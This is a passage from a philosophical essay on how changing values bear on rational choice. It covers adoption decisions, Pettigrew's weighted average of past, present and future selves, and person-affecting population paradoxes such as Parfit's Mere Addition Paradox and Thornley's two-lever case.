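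In Parfit's story, the older man can reason perfectly well and will not return to his earlier values. If the young man had vowed to live in a hut, his wife should release him, since only his later self would bear the hardship and nobody else would lose anything by his release. But if she releases him from giving away his land, the peasants lose a great deal, and that is the best reason for her to refuse.

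Pettigrew gives a modern version of the nobleman's case, without a wife or a promise. Fernando's pension scheme lets him irrevocably commit 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do so now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign. Fernando at least has a stronger claim to the money than the nobleman had to his father's estates, assuming he earns the pension himself. He could also give the same amount from this month's salary, and his retired self could hardly demand it back.

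## Becoming a parent: whose values should decide

Someone deciding whether to adopt a child may expect her values to change only if she adopts, whereas Fernando expects his to change whether or not he signs the pension form. Pettigrew struggled with the decision to adopt for more than a decade. In his example based on it, the person has a close group of friends and spends much of her free time helping to run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults. She prefers this life to being a parent, which would leave her less time for either. But she knows that if she adopted, she would come to love the child and would then prefer being a parent.

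We can illustrate her situation with numbers.

| Outcome | Value to her now | Value to the later self who lives with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting | 4 | 9 |
| Not adopting | 7 | 7 |

If she goes by her present values, she won't adopt. Foresight doesn't change this, because she can foresee what she would come to value without knowing whether those values should count now. Bratman's argument from regret doesn't help either, because she will later be glad of whichever choice she made.

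### Preferring to be a different person

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices like this "big decisions". Pettigrew links her work with the suggestion that we settle them by our higher-order preferences, our preferences about what to prefer. The adopter would ask whether she would rather be someone who puts her friends and the club first or someone who puts a child first.

This can work when the person already welcomes the change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but would like to be a little more frivolous, like his friend Gail. Spending more time with her would probably make him more frivolous, so his present self has a good reason to do it, even though he doesn't yet value what he would gain.

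The adopter may have no such wish. She may now prefer to be someone who puts her friends first, and later prefer to be a devoted parent. Her higher-order preferences then reverse along with her other preferences, and we have to ask which higher-order preferences should count.

Even if a person's wishes about what to want stayed the same, it isn't clear why they should override her actual wants. Someone who doesn't want children but wishes she did could resolve the conflict by giving up the wish. She might have good reason to if she only picked it up from her relatives.

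### What she can't know beforehand

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the adopter may be unable to say how much she would value being a parent. Some experiences teach us things that we can't learn in any other way. The usual example is Frank Jackson's scientist Mary, who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what it is like to see red until she leaves. Paul thinks that many people similarly can't know what a parent's bond with a child feels like until they become parents, however many parents they talk to. Becoming a parent may also change what they care about most.

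Paul objects to deciding by calculation. The adopter may have a best option even if she can't work out which it is, but she can't use the calculation to decide unless she can replace the 9 with a figure of her own.

Paul suggests that the adopter could instead ask how much she wants to find out what it is like to be a parent, whatever the answer turns out to be. Similarly, someone who has never eaten durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate, can't choose based on how it will taste to her, but she can still decide how much she wants to discover its taste.

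Pettigrew objects that discovering the taste of durian and eating durian have the same results, so redescribing the choice doesn't change it. The person would only be ignoring everything she cares about except novelty, and she could just as well ignore everything except morality or beauty. Curiosity also seems a poor reason to adopt a child, since she might satisfy it within a few months and would still have the child to bring up.

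Pettigrew and several other philosophers recommend that a prospective parent treat her future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose she is sure that her application will succeed, and she learns from parents how much they value parenthood.

| Share of parents | Value they put on being a parent |
|---|---|
| 30% | −12 |
| 60% | 3 |
| 10% | 10 |

If she thinks she is equally likely to turn out like any of them, the expected value of being a parent is −3.6 + 1.8 + 1 = −0.8. She can compare this with the value of staying child-free even though she doesn't know what parenthood is like. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, also doubts that Paul has found a problem for rational choice, arguing that we can know in advance what most experiences are like.

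Paul replies that a person who bases her choice on statistics is alienated from her decision, because she has left out her own point of view. Pettigrew answers that the adopter is using other people's experience as evidence about her own. She isn't copying their values, as she would be if she settled a moral question by following the majority.

That seems right, but the evidence may be weak. People who adopt usually wanted a child beforehand, so a reluctant person may not learn much about herself from their reports. Even with perfect evidence, she would learn only how well parenthood would suit the values she'd have as a parent. She would still have to decide how much those values should count.

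Chang describes a different kind of change, in which the choice itself transforms the person. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer in a war zone may become a different sort of person by deciding to go. On Chang's view, committing to an option can create a new reason to choose it. This power has limits, since choosing to jump off a cliff can't make it a good idea. Within those limits, the adopter could see herself as deciding what to care about, not just predicting it. But she could also commit to the child-free life, so Chang's view doesn't settle which commitment she should make.

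### A weighted average of her selves

Pettigrew would have her give some weight to both sets of values. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self as its temporary chief executive. When she makes a decision, she should value each outcome at

a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

where each U is the value that one of her selves puts on that outcome, and each a is the weight she gives to that self. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If she is uncertain about the outcomes, she weights these averages by their probabilities.

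She uses only her present beliefs to estimate the probabilities. Pettigrew thinks her other selves can't complain, because they all want true beliefs and she has made the best use she can of her evidence. They could complain if she used only her present values, because they share no similar goal for their values.

Suppose the adopter gives her present self a weight of w and her later self the rest.

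- Adopting: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w
- Not adopting: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

The options tie when w is 0.4. If w is 0.3, adopting is worth 7.5 and she should adopt. If w is 0.5, it is worth 6.5 and she shouldn't.

This assumes that she is sure to change. Suppose instead that she will come to value adopting at 9 with probability q, and will otherwise still value it at 4. Adopting is then worth 4 + 5q(1 − w), so she should adopt only if q(1 − w) is more than 0.6. Even if she gives her present self a weight of only 0.2, she should adopt only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that her values will change.

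She also has to describe the outcomes in enough detail to cover what each of her selves cares about. If she doesn't now care whether the child is outgoing but would care as a parent, she should treat adopting an outgoing child and adopting a shy one as different outcomes.

### Being glad, or sorry, afterwards

People often defend a choice by saying that they'll be glad they made it. The adopter could say this about either option, so it doesn't help her choose. Pettigrew thinks this reasoning makes the wrong comparison, because it relies on how the later parent would rank her own life against the child-free life she gave up. His average instead uses how much the parent would value being a parent and how much the child-free self would value being child-free.

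Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), considers the opposite kind of case. A person is deciding whether to marry and knows that she will come to prefer whichever option she rejects.

| Choice | Value she will put on the life she has | Value she will put on the other life |
|---|---|---|
| Marry | 6 | 8 |
| Stay single | 3 | 5 |

If she is indifferent now and gives her later self the same weight either way, Pettigrew's rule implies that she should marry, because 6 is more than 3. She will wish she hadn't, but she would have been less satisfied with her life if she had stayed single.

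Pettigrew supports this with a choice between two menus. The first serves lemon sorbet and comes with a pill that makes you love sorbet, but love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The second serves the ice cream and comes with a pill that makes you hate both desserts, the sorbet slightly more. After either meal you will think ice cream is the better dessert, but it still seems sensible to choose the first menu and enjoy the sorbet.

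The answer is less obvious for a marriage, since longing for a different life can spoil the one you have. But the 6 should already reflect any unhappiness this causes.

Being glad afterwards doesn't show that other people treated you properly. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a reluctant person to adopt. Later she loves the child so much that, when she learns what the government did, she says she is glad. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed judging attempts to influence people by whether the people influenced approve of the attempts. By that test the government did nothing wrong, although it seems to have violated her autonomy.

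### When averaging keeps her to a plan

Averaging can also prevent the adopter's preferences from reversing, but only if all her selves use the same weights. Suppose she can foster a child for a year before deciding whether to adopt, and that fostering would give her a parent's values.

| Outcome | Value to her now | Value to her later self |
|---|---|---|
| Never fostering | 7 | 7 |
| Fostering for a year, then stopping | 8 | 4 |
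| Fostering, then adopting | 4 | 9 |

Suppose first that each self favours itself, giving its own values a weight of 0.8 and the other self's values 0.2.

| Outcome | Average calculated now | Average calculated after a year of fostering |
|---|---|---|
| Never fostering | 7 | no longer possible |
| Fostering, then stopping | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Fostering, then adopting | 5 | 8 |

She plans to foster for a year and stop, but after the year she prefers to adopt. If she is naive and doesn't foresee this change, she ends up adopting, the outcome that came last on her first average. If she is sophisticated, she anticipates the change and never fosters. Her earlier and later selves rank the options differently even though each takes the other into account.

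Now suppose both selves use the weights the present self chose, 0.8 for her and 0.2 for the later self. Stopping is worth 7.2 and adopting 5, both now and after the year, so she carries out her plan. If both selves instead give the present self a weight of 0.3, never fostering is worth 7, stopping 5.2 and adopting 7.5, so she plans to foster and adopt, and does so. With fixed weights, each outcome has the same average whenever she calculates it, so her ranking can't reverse unless she learns something new.

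This consistency can require a large sacrifice from the later self. With a fixed weight of 0.8 on the earlier self, she has to give up a child she would now much rather keep, for the sake of values she no longer holds. Pettigrew's complaint about resolute choice applies here too.

Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to fix the weights for life is to count every self equally. He doesn't think rationality requires this. A person may share few memories, beliefs or values with the person she will be in fifty years, so giving that later self an equal say could alienate her from her own decisions. He therefore lets the weights change as one self succeeds another, and accepts that people's preferences will sometimes reverse as a result. As with the theatre tickets, he denies that this makes them irrational.

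### How much weight each self should get

Pettigrew compares a person's duties to her past and future selves with moral duties to other people. Her present self must give some weight to her future selves, because her decision affects them, and may also owe some to past selves who made sacrifices for her. Beyond that, she has a good deal of freedom, so it can be rational for her to adopt even though she doesn't now want to.

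It can be equally rational for her not to, because both 0.3 and 0.5 look like permissible weights for her present self, and they lead to opposite decisions. She also has to choose the weight using her current values, which may tempt her to pick one that gives the answer she already wants.

Following Parfit, Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present self, whether through shared memories and beliefs, similar values, or sacrifices that one self made and the other benefits from.

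Many philosophers think past values should count for nothing. One apparent counterexample is Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always wanted to face death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values don't count, he should call one, but that seems wrong to many people. Pettigrew suspects that Bill is still an atheist at heart and that fear is stopping him from acting on his own values, so he doesn't think the case shows that past values matter. Brenda converts after spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on her way home. Her values really have changed, and it seems fine for her to call a priest.

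Pettigrew bases a better argument on a debt of gratitude. Roshni's grandmother did hard manual work to put Roshni's mother through school, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni. Her grandmother has since died. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but she knows her grandmother wanted her to go. It seems reasonable for her to go for that reason. Pettigrew thinks a person may let the wishes of her own past selves influence her in the same way.

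Suppose that at 25 the adopter went without holidays to buy a house with room for a child. She would then have given adopting a value of 9 and not adopting a value of 3. If she gives that past self a weight of 0.2, and her present and later selves 0.4 each, adopting is worth 7 and not adopting 6.2. If she had left out the past self and weighted the other two equally, she would have stayed child-free.

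Pettigrew acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether we can benefit someone who no longer exists. Gratitude may justify using the house well, but it seems a weak reason to raise a child she doesn't want.

### Are the numbers on the same scale?

These averages are meaningful only if a point of value is the same size for each self. Suppose that, measured on the present self's scale, the later parent would value adopting at 6 rather than 9. Adopting would then be worth 6 − 2w, which is less than 7 whatever weight she chooses.

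We can measure one self's values by offering her gambles. We call her worst outcome 0 and her best 10. If she is indifferent between some outcome and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, that outcome is worth 7 to her. But we chose the 0 and the 10, so we can't learn from these gambles how her scale compares with another self's.

Pettigrew considers several ways to connect the scales. One is to assume that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad and everyone's best equally good. But then a man who imagined ever more horrible tortures would raise the value of his lemon ice cream, because it would be further from the worst thing he could think of.

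The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by imagining being each of them. The adopter would imagine being herself as a parent and compare that with being herself now. If Paul is right, she can't do this.

She could also look for something she will value as much after adopting as before, such as chocolate ice cream. But Pettigrew points out that every full outcome she has to compare includes whether she is a parent, and she will value all of those outcomes differently. At most, chocolate will add the same amount of value before and after. From that she could infer that the two scales have units of the same size, but not whether they have the same zero. Moving the parent's zero would change the value of adopting but not of staying child-free, because the parent exists only if she adopts.

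In Pettigrew's own solution, a person compares the change in how much she values something with the difference in how much she used to value two outcomes. Suppose that before adopting, she values being a parent at 4 if she keeps her friends and at −1 if she loses them. Later, as a parent who has kept her friends, she might judge that the value she places on being a parent has grown by that difference of 5. Its new value on her earlier scale is then 4 + 5 = 9. Two such judgments about different outcomes are enough to connect her earlier and later scales.

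This is easier for her than measuring her feelings from scratch. But a parent who remembers not being one is best placed to make the comparison, and the adopter needs the answer before she becomes a parent. She will again have to rely on other parents, and on her guess about how similar she is to them.

### Becoming easy to please

If every self counts equally, Pettigrew's rule can require people to change their values so that they will be satisfied with whatever they have. He calls this the Stoic objection. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can work to improve it a little, which her past, present and future selves would each value at 4. Or she can leave it as it is and learn to like it, which is worth 2 to her past and present selves and 9 to her future self. Learning to like it has the higher average value, 4.3 compared with 4, but it seems a terrible choice.

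The problem gets worse if every year of her life counts as a separate self. Suppose a pill would make the adopter delighted with a life she now values at 1. She would value it at 1 in the year she decides and at 10 in every later year. After three later years the average would be (1 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 7.75, which is better than the 7 she gets from staying as she is. Her reason to take the pill gets stronger the longer she expects to live.

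Pettigrew suggests that we might give no weight to selves with values that nobody should have, such as a liking for oppression. But people can also sell out in less serious ways, by swapping their ideals for ones that are easier to satisfy. He sees this as a further reason to give less weight to selves with distant values, counting only the values that bear on the decision.

He regards this as an advantage in Fernando's case. The young Fernando needn't give in, however strongly the retired Fernando comes to want the money for his children, because his later values count less the more extreme they are.

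It is harder to accept for the adopter. Suppose she values adopting at 4 now, would value it at 9 as a parent, and gives the later value a weight of 0.65. Adopting is then worth 7.25, and she should go ahead. If she then learns that she would value it at 14, she might cut the later value's weight to 0.25, because 14 is further from her present 4. Adopting would then be worth only 6.5, and she would stay child-free because she would value being a parent more than she had first thought.

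## Creating people in two steps: accepting each step and rejecting the combined action

Someone who adopts a child comes to care about a person she did not care about before. If a planner cares only about people who exist, her values change in a similar way whenever somebody is born. If she also decides how many people are born, her decisions can change her own values.

Suppose a million people live in a country at a welfare level of 10, where any level above 0 makes a life worth living. A planner wants to maximize the total welfare of the people who are alive when she makes each choice. In step 1, she can add a second million people, who would live at level 2, and a small bonus would raise the first million to 10.1. In step 2, once the new people have been born, she can share the land equally, which would put everyone at 7.

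| Outcome | First million | Second million | Total for the first million | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | don't exist | 10 million | 10 million |
| Unequal | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 million | 12.1 million |
| Equal | 7 | 7 | 7 million | 14 million |

When she decides on step 1, only the first million people count, and they gain 0.1 each, so she accepts. After the births, both groups count, and sharing the land raises their total from 12.1 million to 14 million, so she accepts step 2. But she would have refused the two steps together at the start, because the people she then cared about would each have gone from 10 to 7.

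### Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox

The planner's two steps come from Derek Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (2022), Gustaf Arrhenius presents a version that rests on three judgments many people share.

- It is an improvement to add people whose lives are worth living if everyone already there also becomes better off.
- It is an improvement to replace an unequal population with an equal one of the same size and a higher average level.
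- Some population in which everyone has an excellent life is better than any population, however large, in which every life is barely worth living.

If "better than" is transitive, these judgments contradict one another. We can start with a population of excellent lives, add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living, and then equalize everyone's welfare at a level just above that of the added people. The first two judgments imply that the final population is better than the original, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, but the third is that it is worse.

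The planner's people are still doing quite well at 7, but she might go through more rounds. Suppose each later round doubles the population by adding people at level 1, then brings everyone to 4.5 in the second round, 3 in the third and 2.2 in the fourth. Each redistribution raises the total for the people alive at the time, so she accepts every step. After four rounds there are 16 million people at level 2.2, including the million who began at 10.

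Some philosophers hope to avoid the paradox by asking what we may do instead of which outcome is better. We can consistently hold that you may choose Unequal when the only alternative is Original, ought to choose Equal when the only alternative is Unequal, and ought to choose Original when all three are available. These judgments conflict only if permissions carry over from pairs of options to larger sets. Gregory Kavka, who devised the toxin puzzle, proposed that they do. On his principle, if you may choose P over Q and Q over R, you may choose P when all three are available.

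Parfit gave a counterexample. If a woman can only have a child with a mild disability or no child, either choice is permissible. If she can only have the same child without the disability or no child, it is permissible to have no child. But if all three options are open to her, it seems wrong to have the child with the disability.

Arrhenius agrees that Kavka's principle fails, but he shows that the paradox returns without it. He adds a fourth population that is the same size as the equal one and also has no inequality. Its members are slightly better off, but their lives are still barely worth living. It would then be wrong to choose the equal population. If so, he argues, it must also be wrong to choose the unequal one, because its average welfare is lower. It must then be wrong to choose the original population, because all its members would have been better off in the unequal one. And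 if it is wrong to choose a population of excellent lives, it must also be wrong to choose the fourth, where lives are barely worth living, so every option is wrong.

The planner avoids this result at the start because she doesn't yet accept that if choosing Equal is wrong, choosing Unequal is wrong too. At that point she counts only the first million people, who do best in Unequal and worst in Equal. She accepts the claim after the births.

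### The argument against the planner

Her critics can put their objection as an argument with four premises.

1. She may take each step when she takes it.
2. If she may take each step in a sequence, she may carry out the whole sequence.
3. She may not bring about the same result by a single act.
4. It makes no moral difference whether she brings about a result by one act or by several.

The first two premises imply that she may go from Original to Equal in two steps, and the other two imply that she may not. So she has to give up at least one of the four.

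She could hardly give up the ban on the single act, because it would leave each of the first million people 3 points worse off, and they are the only people she cares about. It also seems unpromising to say that dividing an act into steps matters in itself. For example, a landlord who may not evict a family can't make the eviction acceptable by removing the door first and then the roof.

### Two standpoints

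Her best reply is to deny that permitted steps always make a permitted sequence, because that premise overlooks the change in her values between the steps. Each step is acceptable by the values she holds when she takes it, but she never holds values by which both are acceptable. Before the births, she approves of step 1 and disapproves of step 2. After them, she approves of step 2 but can no longer decide whether to take step 1.

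She ranks Unequal above Equal before the births and below it afterwards, without having learned anything new. Her ranking changes because "people who already exist" refers to different people after the births, much as the saver's "now" refers to a different month each time she uses it. One could object that her values never change, since she follows the same rule throughout, but the change in ranking is enough to put her in conflict with her earlier self.

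The reply does show that she never accepts and rejects the same step from the same standpoint, so she doesn't contradict herself at any one time. If one planner had held office before the births and another after, nobody would call either inconsistent.

The reply also seems to assume that the later planner is content with the result, but she may not be. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* discusses theories on which, other things being equal, we may, but don't have to, create people who would have good lives. The planner's theory is one of these. Many people who hold such views also believe that existing can't be better for a person than not existing. If that's right, staying in Original would have been no worse for the second million and 3 points better for each of the first million. The later planner should then wish she had never taken step 1, even though she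 was right to take step 2 once the people existed.

To avoid this regret, she could hold that a life at level 7 is better for the newcomers than no life at all. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, argues that such comparisons make sense. If a person exists, her life can be better for her than not existing, even though never existing would not have been worse for her if she had never existed. If the later planner accepts this, she can weigh a gain of 7 for each newcomer against a loss of 3 for each of the others and endorse the result. So the value-change reply works best for a planner who accepts a comparison that many people drawn to her view reject.

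### If she sees it coming

```
Before --- refuse step 1 ------------------------------> Original
   |
   +------ accept step 1 --- After --- refuse step 2 --> Unequal
                               |
                               +------ accept step 2 --> Equal
```

A sophisticated planner first considers the choice she will face after the births. She predicts that she will then prefer Equal, so accepting step 1 means exchanging 10 for 7. She refuses it and stays in Original.

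If she foresees all this and takes step 1 anyway, she can't excuse herself by pointing out that her values changed. She brought about the change, and by the values she had at the time she gave up 3 points for each person in return for a bonus of 0.1. She has a much better excuse if nobody could have predicted that step 2 would become possible. Suppose she gives it a probability of p. Step 1 then gives each of the first million an expected level of

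10.1(1 − p) + 7p,

which is more than 10 only if p is below about 3.2 per cent. She doesn't need to be at all sure that step 2 will follow to have a good reason to refuse.

She could do slightly better than Original if she could lock in Unequal, for example with a law against ever sharing the land. Each of the first million would gain up to 0.1 from the lock. A resolute planner wouldn't need the law, because she would take step 1 and refuse step 2. But both planners create a million people at level 2 and decide in advance not to help them, knowing that they will later care about these people as much as anyone else. The social media user's app restricts only her, whereas the planner's self-control keeps the newcomers at level 2, and it's hard to see why they should accept a promise she made before they were born.

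### When her values stay the same

We can also test the reply with a case in which the planner's values don't change. Suppose she signs an order for the births on Monday and is asked on Tuesday to sign another for sharing the land later. Nobody will be born until next year, so on Tuesday she still counts only the first million and refuses. A planner who signs both orders, but would have rejected a single order with the same effects, can't say that her standpoint shifted between them.

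Somebody who believes all three of Parfit's judgments at once thinks that Unequal is better than Original, Equal is better than Unequal, and Original is better than Equal. Her preferences are circular, like the academic's, and they need a different defence.

Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* examines a similar argument against a view about rescue. On this view, many smaller harms can outweigh a greater one only if they are serious enough by comparison. Wu imagines someone who knows in advance that they can save one of two groups on each of three days.

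| Day | One group | The other group | Whom the view tells you to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | the 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | the 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | the 1 life |

By Wednesday evening the rescuer has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, and passed over twice as many of each. Her values were the same on all three days, yet if she had faced a single choice between the two totals, she should have saved the larger one.

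Wu distinguishes two perspectives on such choices. You take the Immediate Perspective when you consider only what the present choice will affect, including your later options. You take the Planning Perspective when you look at all the sequences open to you and choose one with the best result. He thinks the argument is persuasive because it assumes that both perspectives govern the same choice. In ordinary cases they lead to the same decision, so we rarely notice the assumption.

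The philosopher Joe Horton objects that it would be absurd to require three separate rescues but forbid the rescuer to do them all at once. Wu grants that this is a forceful objection to the Immediate Perspective, but thinks it assumes the Planning Perspective.

Wu suggests that the Immediate Perspective may suit the rescuer because each choice affects different people, and we shouldn't mix one group's claims with another's. He is more inclined to use the Planning Perspective when several choices affect the same person. This reasoning doesn't help the planner much, because both her steps affect the first million, who receive the bonus and then lose the land. They can reasonably ask her to consider the two steps together.

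Wu also gives a simpler example in which each step is permitted but the sequence seems not to be. Suppose you can't rank coffee above tea or tea above coffee, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change that. On Monday you may choose tea over coffee plus $1, and on Tuesday you may choose coffee over tea plus $1. You end up with one tea and one coffee, when the opposite choices would have given you the same drinks and $2. This gives us reason to doubt that a sequence of permitted steps is always permitted, even when nobody's values change. But you have still wasted $2, and rejecting that principle doesn't justify the waste.

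### A loss by both standards

The planner's choices could be wasteful too. Suppose she could also choose at the start to create the second million and share everything with them from the beginning. Everyone would live at 8, because nobody would have to redraw boundaries later. She rejects this option because the first million would fall from 10 to 8. She then takes step 1 for the bonus and, after the births, step 2, which leaves everyone at 7.

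Both of her selves rank this outcome below the option she turned down. Her earlier self would rather have had the first million at 8 than at 7, and her later self would rather have had everyone at 8. Her change in values explains how she reached this outcome, but she can't answer her critics by saying that they are judging her later choice by values she has given up, because her later values also favor the option she turned down.

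### Three trades with Alice

*Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a quicker money pump. Many people agree with the philosopher Jan Narveson that we should make people happy but needn't care about creating happy people. The post's example has three worlds that differ only in what happens to Alice. In World 1 she will never exist, in World 2 she will be slightly happy, and in World 3 she will be very happy.

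| Trade | Price | Why someone with this intuition accepts |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 to World 2 | receives $0.01 | creating a happy person is neutral, and the cent is a gain |
| World 2 to World 3 | pays $1.00 | Alice will exist, so it is good to make her happier |
| World 3 to World 1 | receives $0.01 | not creating a happy person is neutral, and the cent is a gain |

She is back in World 1 and has lost $0.98. The last trade doesn't kill Alice. It prevents her from coming into existence.

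Giving a little value to the creation of happy people doesn't help. Suppose it counts for a tenth as much as making existing people happier, and a very happy life for Alice is worth 2 units before this discount. Someone with this view will move to World 2 for nothing, pay 1 unit to move to World 3, and then accept half a unit to return to World 1, because they count preventing Alice's existence as a loss of only 0.2 units. The round trip leaves them half a unit worse off.

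A commenter pointed out that each main family of person-affecting views refuses one of the three trades.

| View | What counts | Trade it can refuse | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | people who exist now | World 2 to World 3 | Alice doesn't exist yet |
| Actualism | people who will in fact exist | World 3 to World 1 | if we refuse, Alice will exist, so her welfare counts |
| Necessitarianism | people who will exist whatever we choose | World 2 to World 3 | Alice's existence depends on our choice |
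| Harm minimisation | how far people fall short of the welfare they could have had | World 1 to World 2 | Alice would be only slightly happy when she could have been very happy |

The post's author replied that he was writing about the intuitions ordinary people have, not about philosophers' theories. He described all of these views except actualism to someone who didn't know the subject, and that person found them ridiculous. The commenter then concluded, rightly, it seems, that the trades give people a reason to replace the rough intuition with a more careful person-affecting view, but that we would need other arguments to show that they should give up such views altogether.

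The post also explains why the agent doesn't foresee the second trade. Its author is criticising a local decision rule, which judges each trade without regard to later ones, as a naive chooser does. A global rule chooses a whole policy at once, so it can compare all three worlds and ignore happy people who don't exist in all of them. This avoids the loss, but he thinks it leads to other problems. One could also give the local rule information about its later choices, but he doubts that this would work well.

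That third method is sophisticated choice, and it works against these particular trades. If refusing a trade ends the dealing, she sees at the second trade that paying $1 would just lead her through World 3 back to World 1. She doesn't care whether Alice exists, so she keeps her dollar and stays in World 2, a cent richer than when she started.

A dealer could still exploit her with the money pump used on the academic. Suppose she starts in World 3. The dealer offers to leave her alone for 50 cents. If she refuses, he'll offer her 2 cents to move to World 2, and if she refuses that, 1 cent to move to World 1. She would accept the last offer. Knowing this, she would take the 2 cents instead, and Alice would be only slightly happy. So she pays 50 cents at the start to keep Alice very happy, which she could have done for nothing by refusing every offer. Her values never change, so she can't reply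 that they did.

The timing of the trades matters a lot to a presentist. Suppose Alice is born between the first trade and the second. The presentist now cares about her and pays the dollar. Nobody can offer him the third trade, because Alice already exists. He ends up 99 cents poorer with a very happy Alice. He would have rejected this result at the start, because nobody who existed then gains from it. If he foresees this, he refuses the first cent. His case then has the same structure as the planner's.

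Another commenter found this unbelievable and didn't see how the right choice under an ethical theory could change merely because time had passed. He asked whether someone offered the second trade while Alice's mother was in labour would have to ring the hospital before deciding whether to accept. He also objected to a theory on which you should obstruct your own later choices.

A defender of person-affecting views replied with an example about parenthood. He imagines three options: having no child, having a child and being a mediocre parent, or having a child and working very hard at parenting. He prefers mediocre parenting to having no child, because it's better for him and no worse for the child. When he considers everyone impartially, working very hard is better than mediocre parenting. But he prefers having no child to working that hard. With all three options open, he has no child.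 He gives up the life he would have liked as a mediocre parent, but he thinks that's his own business, because there is no child to complain.

This is a good reply to the complaint about obstructing later choices, at least when obstructing them means refusing the first step. But ringing the hospital is still odd. A presentist has to accept that a birth changes what he ought to do even if he learns nothing new from it.

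### Two levers

Thornley describes a case in which no second step benefits the person created in the first. Amy would have a barely good life, at level 1, and Bobby would have a wonderful life, at level 100. You must create exactly one of them. Thornley calls a person-affecting view narrow if it permits you to create Amy and wide if it requires you to create Bobby. Wide views are attractive because most people think it would be wrong to choose Amy. But they also imply that you may create nobody when your only options are to create Bobby or nobody.

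Now suppose that two levers settle the matter.

| | Leave it up | Pull it down |
|---|---|---|
| Left lever | no Amy | Amy exists at level 1 |
| Right lever | Bobby exists at level 100 | no Bobby |

You decide about the left lever first and can't reverse that decision. A wide view seems to let you pull the left lever, which creates Amy, because you may create someone with a good life. It then seems to let you pull the right lever, which prevents Bobby's creation, because you needn't create him. Now suppose the levers are tied together, so that you must pull both or neither. You are then choosing between Amy and Bobby, and the wide view forbids you to pull the levers. In both cases, pulling both levers would result in your creating Amy and not Bobby.

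Thornley considers three ways to respond.

A permissive wide view always lets you pull both levers separately, so what you may do depends on whether someone has tied them together, which seems irrelevant. Suppose a woman could have a less happy child now, a happier one later, or both. The view also wrongly lets her have only the less happy child, which is the kind of conclusion wide views were supposed to avoid.

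A restrictive wide view never lets you pull both levers. If you created Amy decades ago, you must now create Bobby. Suppose a friend asks you whether to have a child. On this view, you would have to ask about your friend's past choices. If your friend already has a child whose life is worse than the new child's would be, your friend must have the new child. If your friend once declined to have a child who would have been happier than this one, your friend must not have this one, however wonderful its life would be.

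Intermediate views might forbid pulling both levers only if you foresaw the second choice when you made the first, or already intended not to create Bobby. They handle the friend's case a little better. But Thornley doubts that intentions affect what a person may do, rather than just how much we should blame her, and he also argues against all wide views at once. If it is wrong to pull the levers when they are tied together, and tying them makes no moral difference, then it is wrong to pull both when they are separate. So once you have pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one. If past choices make no moral difference either, it is wrong to pull the right lever even if you never pulled the left. That would mean you must create Bobby, which contradicts every person-affecting view.

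The philosopher Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers matters because it removes two options, creating both people and creating neither. His idea was that perhaps you may create Amy alone only when those options are available. Thornley replies with a case in which you have four buttons, for creating Amy alone, Bobby alone, both, or neither. Risberg's suggestion implies that you may press the button for Amy alone even though the button for Bobby alone is beside it, which few supporters of wide views would want to allow.

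They could borrow a better answer from sophisticated choice. Before you pull either lever, you shouldn't start on a course that ends with Amy alone, because you could still have Bobby alone. This applies whether the levers are tied or separate, and it applies to the buttons too. If you expect that you won't create Bobby later, you should leave the left lever up. Once you have created Amy, you can no longer have Bobby alone, so you may decline to create him. Tying the levers therefore makes no difference to someone who plans ahead, although it still matters at the second lever if she has already pulled the first.

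Thornley would still count that as a defect. He would also dislike making the permissibility of creating Amy depend on a prediction about Bobby, since it seems odd to warn a friend against having a child because she probably won't have another. But the answer treats the levers the same way the planner treats her two steps, and most of its oddity comes from the wide view's original claim that being able to create Bobby can make it wrong to create Amy.

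A resolute chooser could say that past choices do matter, because she adopted a plan to create Bobby after Amy and should keep to it. Thornley responds by asking for whose sake she must create Bobby, which doesn't require him to reject resolute choice in general. It can't be for Amy's sake, since Amy already exists and the second lever won't affect her. If it is for Bobby's sake, or for nobody's, she would have the same reason even if Amy had never been born.

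Thornley's question also shows why a change of values doesn't help wide views. In the planner's case, the births gave her a million new people to care about, and step 2 improved their lives, so she had a new reason to act differently. Creating Amy may also give you someone new to care about, but the right lever doesn't affect her. Bobby doesn't exist when you decide about either lever, so Amy's birth doesn't make a presentist care more about him.

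Someone's values could also change for some other reason. She might want a child at 25, have Amy, and no longer want children at 40. That would explain why she doesn't create Bobby, and we might blame her less than someone who had planned it all along. But the change wouldn't affect whether a wide view permits her to decline. A wide view that lets her decline would also let her decline if her values had stayed the same, and one that requires her to create Bobby would still require it after she lost interest.

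### Dasgupta's two stages

The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a way of choosing that stops the planner at the start without requiring her to predict her later values. In the first stage, she compares only options with the same number of people and discards the worse ones. In the second, she chooses the remaining option that is best for the people who already exist.

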